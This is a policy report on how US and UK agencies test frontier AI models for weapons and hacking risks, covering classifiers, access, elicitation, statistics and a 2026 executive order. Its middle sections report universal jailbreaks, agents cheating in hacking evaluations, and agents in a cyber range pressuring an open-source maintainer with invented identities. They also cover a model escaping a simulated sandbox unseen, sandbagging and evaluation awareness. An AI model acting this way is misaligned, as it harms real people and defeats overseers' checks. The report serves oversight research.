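The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and oversees the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Its work with Anthropic is the clearest public example of the government applying its weapons expertise to a commercial model.

From April 2024, NNSA experts tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The experts used a year of these tests to list signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into benign and concerning ones. The company and the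 agency developed more than 300 artificial prompts to test it without using customers' conversations. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic used it on real Claude traffic and said early data suggested it worked well. The test had only about 300 prompts, which is few for a product with so many users. Even if all of them had been harmless, zero false alarms could not rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 1 percent. A persistent person could also rephrase a question until the classifier missed it.

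The collaboration shows how an agency can use secret knowledge without revealing all of it. The NNSA supplied warning signs and checked answers, while Anthropic wrote the software and ran it. But the agency had no power to make Anthropic take part, and it could not compel a less willing company either.

The laboratories have also worked on biology. In 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced an evaluation with OpenAI to measure how much GPT-4o could help experts carry out and troubleshoot standard laboratory tasks, using harmless materials. A study of that kind could provide evidence about experts, which the trial of 153 novices did not.

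Most of the laboratories' AI work, however, involves using models. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its supercomputer Venado, which researchers at all three NNSA laboratories share, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to have its laboratories develop scientific AI models with industry. These partnerships give the laboratories useful experience and secure machines, but they could also leave a laboratory judging a company whose models its scientists depend on.

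### The NSA and CISA

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend their networks. Both have staff on the TRAINS Taskforce. Under the voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June 2026, they and the Treasury are developing a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director can decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to Senator Budd's office.

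The NSA probably knows more than any other candidate agency about how foreign governments break into networks, but it is an awkward source of public warnings. Its results may be classified, which would prevent hospitals from seeing and acting on them. The NSA also exploits software flaws to spy on foreign targets, so it may sometimes want to keep secret a flaw that Ramzanali would want the government to help fix. CISA is better placed to warn hospitals and phone companies. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems, but it mostly has to persuade private operators.

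Another objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside the process can catch errors. It proposes adding assessors from research centers that the Defense Department already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Those centers have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, but the extra step would add time and expense.

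### Biodefense experts

Biodefense has no equivalent of the NNSA. The government's experts are spread across the military, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and several National Laboratories, which makes it harder to put one agency in charge. The TRAINS Taskforce is useful partly because it brings some of these experts together.

The government also has less of a monopoly on knowledge about biological weapons. Scientists publish much of the research on dangerous pathogens, and universities and companies employ many people who can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work. But outsiders usually lack classified intelligence on which groups are trying to make a biological weapon and where they are getting stuck. A tester who had it could concentrate on the steps where a model's help would matter most.

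### The argument from government expertise

The case for federal leadership starts with the need for testers who can tell whether a model's answer about building a weapon is right. Without that knowledge, a tester could mistake a confident but harmless wrong answer for a dangerous one, or overlook a minor detail about a material or measurement that a weapon builder may need. The people who can judge answers about nuclear weapons can't lawfully share the details with an uncleared company or auditor. Anthropic said that the sensitivity of the information makes these risks hard for a company to evaluate alone, as quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

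Two months before the hearing, OpenAI made a broader version of the argument in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper lists government capabilities that OpenAI says no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in CBRN defense and secure computing environments. OpenAI wanted CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once the agency had the capacity, and to recommend fixes without the power to block a release. Since OpenAI argued for a federal role that would bind it, the company can't easily dismiss Cantwell's premise. It also stood to gain, because it wanted the federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks.

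The argument for federal testing is strongest for nuclear weapons, but that may also be where AI adds the least danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) argues that physical barriers and mature security systems substantially reduce AI-related risks to nuclear materials and facilities, unlike in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum represents AI developers, but its point about physical barriers is sound.

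Some tests need government expertise, so federal experts must take part in them, but a company or private tester could still run them. Government scientists could write the questions and judge the answers, and the tester could do everything else. The NNSA's work on the classifier came close to this arrangement. To show that federal agencies should lead all the tests, Cantwell would need a further reason, such as the conflict of interest when a company tests its own product.

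### Staff, money and computing power

CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spread over two years. The UK's AISI has almost six times that $15 million and more than three times CAISI's staff. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some findings only in private.

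The workload is heavy for an office of that size. OpenAI released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 between about March and July 2026, or one every two months. If all five companies with agreements kept that pace, they would release about 30 models a year, not counting Chinese models. CAISI's entire $15 million would come to $500,000 per model, and that money also has to pay for standards work and the testing of foreign models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations in the 21 months after its first agreements, so it may be able to keep up with the number of releases, but it is much less clear that it could examine every model in depth.

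Outside estimates of what CAISI needs are far higher. IFP, a Washington policy institute, calculated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks the administration had already given it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed an enlarged center with an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up with secure computers and specialized staff. In a House committee, the California Republican Jay Obernolte proposed amending a bill to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported it.

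More funding alone would not solve the hiring problem, because federal salaries are far below what AI companies pay the same researchers and ordinary federal hiring is slow. OpenAI recommended special authority to hire quickly at competitive pay, and temporary government posts for industry experts. Those posts would bring in current knowledge, but some of the testers would soon return to the companies they had tested.

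OpenAI also called for CAISI to have access to classified computers capable of running frontier models. The NNSA laboratories already have such computers, but testing would compete with weapons research for time on them.

If a mandatory system kept models off the market until CAISI finished testing them, such shortages would delay releases across the industry as well as affect the quality of the tests. OpenAI's plan avoids the delays by letting a developer release its model without penalty when CAISI misses a deadline, but a government that wanted to weaken the law could then underfund the testers. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that regimes with weak institutional capacity got less compliance. The study covered rules for protecting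 facilities and data, but a testing requirement would also depend on the capacity of its administrators.

### Skills outside government

Cantwell's side does not claim that federal agencies are the best testers for everything. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that when she published her framework in October, a Democratic committee aide said tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise. The aide said a third party might have the expertise to test whether agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments. The Hugging Face investigation by METR and Redwood Research, both outside government, supports the point about third parties.

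The government has some of these skills. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and Transformer describes the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. But the government's secret knowledge gives it no special advantage in testing for deception, which mainly requires good access to the model and its records, and experience with how models behave.

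CAISI has already shared testing work with a private company. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, developed with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models usually answered even when they identified a question as having a possible harmful use.

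The government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed its experience in building tests. The two kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said the company could repeat the process in any field the government cared about, but that the government had to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. Scale has a business interest in that division of labor, but the arrangement would let a few federal staff cover more models than they could test alone, as long as they knew enough to notice when a contractor's test was poor.

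## How a government test of a frontier model works, and what it can miss

Government testers get access to a frontier model and choose a threat to test for. They set tasks, try to draw out the model's best performance, and compare the results with those of people or older models. They then attack the safeguards, report their findings, and test again after any fixes. CAISI has published few evaluations since June 2026, so most public examples come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

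### Access to the model

No agency can test every model. In its first year, AISI focused on those that seemed likely to match or surpass the most capable models then available.

The simplest access is through the public interface that customers use. It shows how the finished product behaves, but when the model refuses a request, testers can't tell whether the model could have done the task. So they also want a version with some safeguards off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI can switch off developers' filters against hacking for its tests. The deepest access is to the model's parameters, or weights, which lets testers retrain the model, study its internal activity and run it on their own isolated machines. For a closed-weight model, testers need the developer to grant this access.

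Testers also need records of a model's reasoning. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade outside assessments by how much the assessor has to rely on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest of four levels. At the highest level, an assessor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but they do not consider the top two levels feasible yet. A law that gives federal testers a right to access a model would therefore accomplish little unless it also specifies the kind of access.

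### From a threat to a set of tasks

A threat scenario describes who the attacker is, what skills and equipment they already have, and where they would get stuck. These details matter because a model's clear explanation of basic laboratory technique might help a beginner but would add nothing for a trained biologist. Government testers can draw on intelligence about real groups when they write the scenario. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that any vetting system should require consultation with agencies that hold classified information.

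Hacking tests come closer to the real threat than tests in other areas. In the simpler ones, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by analyzing a program or exploiting a flaw in it, and a computer can check the answer at once. To test longer attacks, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end. It failed another simulated attack, on an industrial control system, which no model had completed at the time. The AI news site The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 got stuck on the ordinary office-network steps, before it reached the industrial equipment. These ranges had no active defenders, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so success on them is weak evidence of how a model would perform against a well-defended network.

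Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a person make a dangerous pathogen, so testers use substitutes: written questions about laboratory problems, practical work with harmless materials, and trials comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't. AISI compares models' performance in biology and chemistry with that of experts with doctorates. In October 2026, AISI also reported testing whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection. Each substitute leaves something out. For example, a procedure that works with a harmless microbe may fail with a dangerous one.

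Tests for nuclear risks depend most on cleared government staff, such as the NNSA experts who questioned Claude. The staff can't rehearse the whole process of building a weapon, but they can ask the model about separate parts of it and judge whether the answers would save a weapon builder time.

### Why some tasks and results stay secret

Testers keep tasks private so that developers can't train on them, as with DualChem, and so that the correct answers don't help anyone build a weapon. Results can be sensitive too. An attacker can use a finding that one model is unusually good at one step to choose a model, and a list of the steps tested may reveal what intelligence agencies know or fear.

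Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise between secrecy and outside scrutiny, in which assessors publish a summary or redacted version of their report and give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. An agency could also disclose much about its methods without revealing any of the test tasks. Readers could better judge how much confidence a result deserves if they knew how many times the agency ran the model, what access it had and how much computing power it allowed.

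### Drawing out the model's best performance

A capable model may score low because the test was weak. Testers reduce that risk through elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. They give it suitable tools, improve their instructions, and allow it enough time and computing power.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the last of these matters. AISI varied how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) an agent could use on each task. It then estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the most capable models, the horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model could complete a simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours until it had at least 30 million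 tokens. An official who saw only the results at 2.5 million tokens would have badly underestimated the same models.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed token budget understates the newest models' abilities most. AISI's remedy is to test at several budgets and plot the scores. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. AISI is also trying to define the smallest budget that gives an informative result. Larger budgets don't always help. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because a model can't check its own medical answers the way it can check a program by running it.

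Testers also have to read the transcripts of what the model did. When AISI examined 6,390 of them, it found refusals and faulty use of tools, both of which can make a model score below its ability. Cheating can raise a score, and every model that AISI checked for it in hacking tests sometimes tried to get an answer by means the rules did not allow. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a result, and it knows of no case in which successful cheating inflated a published score. But it says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it warns that pressure to work quickly could leave outside testers without enough time to check.

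Officials need a baseline to interpret a model's score. They can compare it with human scores to see whether the model performs like a student or a specialist, and with an older model's score to see whether the new model adds to an existing danger. In 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Delaying a new closed model protects very few people if it is no more dangerous than models anyone can already download. But if it is far ahead, defenders may have only four to seven months before an open-weight model catches up.

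### Safeguards, the report and the retest

AISI tests safeguards separately from ability, because a more capable model is not always easier to misuse. Specialists try to find a jailbreak, which is a way to get the model to give help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a category of requests. AISI reported in 2025 that the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, but that they could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

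GPT-5.5 went through this sequence in the spring of 2026. Before release, OpenAI tested the model itself, which included having specialists try to misuse it for hacking and biology, and said it was releasing GPT-5.5 with its strongest safeguards yet. AISI's specialists then developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify whether the final version worked because of a configuration problem.

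The episode supports Cantwell's objection to self-certification, since outside testers found a serious weakness that remained after the company's own review. It also shows the need for a retest, because without one a government knows that a developer responded to a finding but not whether the response solved the problem. A mandatory system would need a rule for cases where the agency can't complete a retest. Otherwise, a faulty test setup could hold up a safe model or let an unsafe one through.

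A useful report states exactly which version of the model the agency tested, which tools and safeguards the model had, and what the agency did not examine. Sexton calls a finding that a model is safe "an assessment, not a scientific fact." One reason for that caution is the arithmetic of repeated testing.

### What zero successes can show

AI models do not give the same answer every time, so testers run each task repeatedly. If a model succeeds at a harmful task with probability p on each try, the probability that testers see no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average, testers who run the task 50 times will miss the ability about 95 percent of the time.

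Testers usually face the reverse problem. They have seen no successes in n runs and want to know how high the true success rate, p, could still be. To find the upper 95 percent bound, they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for p. For more than a few dozen runs, this bound is very close to 3/n.

| Test runs | Chance of missing an ability that works once in 1,000 tries | Upper 95% bound after zero successes |
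|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | about 6% |
| 300 | 74% | about 1% |
| 3,000 | 5% | about 0.1% |

A model that fails a task 50 times in a row could still succeed as often as once in every 17 tries. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the agency needs about 3,000 runs of the task with no successes.

Whether such a rare success matters depends on the threat. A hacker can automate the attempts and see immediately when one works, and 3,000 attempts would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. But a beginner who gets 1,000 different procedures for making a pathogen has no easy way to tell which one is right.

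For a short question, a computer can finish 3,000 runs in hours, but experts may have to grade the answers. At 15 minutes each, grading would take one person 750 hours, or almost 19 working weeks. For long hacking tasks, the runs themselves take much longer. CAISI's extra tests of GPT-5.6 took about two weeks, or 336 hours. If each attempt lasts seven hours, one copy of a model running day and night can make 48 attempts in that time, so more than 60 copies would have to run at once to reach 3,000. At 30 million tokens per attempt, those runs would use 90 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, a single task would cost $450,000, nearly all of the $500,000 per model that CAISI's whole budget would allow. A developer could supply the computing power free, but the agency would then depend on the company it was testing.

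A review lasting a few weeks can thus find abilities that a model shows fairly often. It can also set a useful upper limit on how often rarer ones appear in a few short tasks, but it can't rule out rare successes across hundreds of long tasks. The limit applies only to the conditions tested. If every run uses the same poor instructions, even 3,000 failures provide little evidence about what a more skillful user could achieve.

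Testers can learn more from a limited number of runs by dividing a task into stages. If an attack has five stages and the model passes each one a quarter of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the whole attack about once in 1,000 tries. Fifty runs of the full attack would probably show no success, but fifty runs starting at each stage would almost certainly reveal the model's ability at all five, and testers could estimate the overall risk from those results. AISI has also released software that keeps testing only where the results are not yet precise enough.

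### Containing the test

Each run with the safeguards off also adds to the risk of an accident. Two days before Cantwell's hearing, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It found that in 10 of those runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

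In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools; they had not broken out of the sandbox. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and the activity began on July 25, three days before anyone noticed. Some runs contained a mistake that led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, but other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI acknowledged that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

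The accident happened even though AISI has far more money and staff than CAISI. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On October 1, it said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reassessed how it designs them, and could resume most of its work. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns testers not to rely only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. It tells them to use credentials they can quickly revoke and to practice emergency shutdowns.

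Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that detecting an incident afterward would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). But monitoring during a test has limits too. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news summary of later AISI research, describes simulations in which a monitor could see an agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught almost every attempt when escaping required the most complex actions. A strong sandbox and a monitor together therefore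 protect much better than a monitor alone.

These precautions also take time. AISI's pause lasted about two months. If a law had required AISI's approval before release, models awaiting the riskiest tests could have been delayed for that long, or the government would have had to allow their release without those tests.

### When the model suspects a test

Test results are a good guide to a model's later behavior only if the model acts the same way in both settings. That assumption is less safe when a model recognizes that it may be under test, which is called evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of cases in one test.

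Anthropic uses a narrower measure. Its investigators look at a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a situation as a test and that this affects a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The 96 percent figure counts runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test, even if its behavior did not change. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. A regulator needs that information more than it needs to know how often a model suspects a test.

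*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American models.

A model's awareness that it is being tested causes the most trouble in tests of how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users. In a test of ability, a success is still good evidence of a dangerous ability, because suspecting a test doesn't make a model less able to exploit a software flaw. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have deliberately done worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has run an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

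Testers can try to make their tests more realistic, but hiding every clue is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures, and had worked out who one of its human operators was.

Testers can also change how they read the results. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the test in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise testers to treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation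 as simulated. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, since the model may not behave the same way in ordinary use.

A third response is to examine the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but this is becoming less informative. In May 2026, AISI warned that AI systems might become harder to oversee, drawing on 25 expert interviews (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, *Loss of Oversight*). By December, its researchers had found that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). For example, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful,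 especially for misconduct that requires long reasoning.

Testers can also check their conclusions against the model's behavior after release. Ordinary customer requests contain fewer signs of a test, and a developer's records cover far more interactions than any agency could stage. This check requires lawful access to usage data and protection for customers' privacy.

### Abilities that appear after release

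A model can become more dangerous after it passes a test. Better software around the model can let it plan longer attacks or use more tools. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that such changes can call for new safeguards even when the model stays the same. Falling prices can also increase the danger, because an attempt that needs 50 million tokens may be too expensive for most attackers this year but affordable next year.

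Retraining can also restore an ability that a developer tried to remove. AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and did little damage to other abilities, but later retraining could undo its effect.

The usual reply is continuous testing. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to expire when any of them no longer holds. They would combine periodic in-depth reviews with automatic monitoring, and add a review after a new release or a serious incident. Sexton proposes that oversight continue throughout development and after release, and that any decision to block or release a model be temporary and, where possible, reversible. Oversight during development would also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that led the attack on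 Hugging Face.

Continuous testing would require more staff and money, so an agency would need a way to set priorities. New tools that let a model operate other computers deserve more attention than a small update to a chatbot's tone. Developers would have to report significant changes, and "significant" would have to be defined clearly enough that developers could not interpret it to suit themselves.

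Continuous testing helps less with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once their weights are published. Before then, testers would have to retrain the model with about as much effort as a determined attacker would spend, to see which dangerous abilities they could bring out.

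## The voluntary federal review created in June 2026

When Cantwell spoke on July 30, the federal government was already setting up a way to examine frontier models before their release. President Trump had ordered it in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026. The Federal Register published the order on June 5 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can choose whether to take part. However, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a separate power, which forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and critics have since disputed how voluntary the review is in practice.

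### What the order provides

Trump gave three officials 60 days to design the review: the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary acting through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through the director of CISA. They had to consult several White House offices and the Commerce Department, which would act through NIST.

Their first task was to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities," with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers. Developers and researchers receive the assessments only "as appropriate."

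The second task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property;
- help the government choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

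Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners," so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe them instead as a period before public release. The order sets 30 days as a maximum and sets no minimum. Gizmodo reported that a May draft had a 90-day window. The difference matters most for long hacking tasks. If each attempt takes seven hours, testers need about 30 copies of a model running at once to finish 3,000 attempts in 30 days, but only about 10 to finish in 90 days.

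The order gives reviewers no power to delay a release or to make a developer fix what they find. Trump also ruled out reading the section on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." That clause limits only what officials may do under that section. The order preserves every power that departments already have by law and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer can't use the clause to stop a department that relies on some other authority.

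The threshold covers only the first of the three dangers Cantwell named, not biological or nuclear weapons. CAISI can still test for those dangers under its own agreements with developers. Trump did not mention the Energy Department or its laboratories in this part of the order, although the officials in charge may bring in other agencies.

Another part of the order resembles the early-warning system that Ramzanali described at the hearing. It creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can work together to find software flaws and distribute patches. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the order relies on existing funds. The Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 money for the clearinghouse,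 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

The Congressional Research Service also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Companies that take part may face probing questions about their models' design and training data. The government could also give hackers a new target by collecting sensitive details about many models in one place.

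### The framework completed in August

On August 3, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" of August 1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, the administration went through the framework with a group of companies that also included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

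The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Outsiders had expected to see at least some of it, because the order classifies the hacking benchmarks but not the framework. An official said the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

The public's information therefore comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. "National security risks" could include help with biological or nuclear weapons, but the benchmarks the order requires measure only hacking ability.

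Officials from several offices carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This gives reviewers a model very similar to the one customers will use, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem. It also leaves out models that a company never intends to release.

During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who has access. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models," without specifying whose employees. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework restricts a company's internal use of its model for up to a month, which few earlier proposals had done. But the order's insider-risk requirement concerns the government's access, so the limit may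 apply only to federal employees.

The framework excludes open-weight models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release, so it does not cover Kimi K3 and the other Chinese models that worry US officials. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Another source said companies take part to stay in the US government's "good graces," which Chinese developers don't care about. CAISI can still test such models once they are public, as it did with Kimi K3.

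American companies that publish their models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. It spares them a review, which could help them catch up with the leaders. But Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

Companies also have trouble finding out whether the framework applies to them. The law firm Mintz notes in *AI: The Washington Report* (2026) that state laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois use thresholds based on computing power. A developer can calculate in advance whether it will cross those thresholds, but the framework's threshold is classified, so the developer has to ask the government. Semafor reported that companies that were not at the August briefing had an even harder choice, because they would have to decide whether to join without having seen the terms.

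Some of this secrecy is defensible, because test tasks have to stay private to be useful and a company that knew the exact threshold might design a model to score just below it. Those reasons do not apply to the deadlines, the agencies' responsibilities or a company's right to answer a finding. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

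### The Commerce Department's order of June 12

Before the administration finished the framework, it had shown that it could remove a model from the market without one. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5, which was available to the public, and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

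Anthropic could not identify its foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the shutdown as the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a license. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited the risk that those services would exploit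 the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

The department sends such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown found several weak points in its legal basis:

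- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the view that remote access to software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over such access.
- It used a regulation about particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country.

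The firm did think the public record supported the concern about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported hacking abilities. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Export controls are also a poor way to make a model safe, because they restrict foreigners. The models went offline for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. With such a check, it could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the models.

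Mayer Brown reports that the episode began when another American company told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It described the technique as asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and said that this had turned up only minor flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government had published neither the order nor its reasons when Just Security examined the case.

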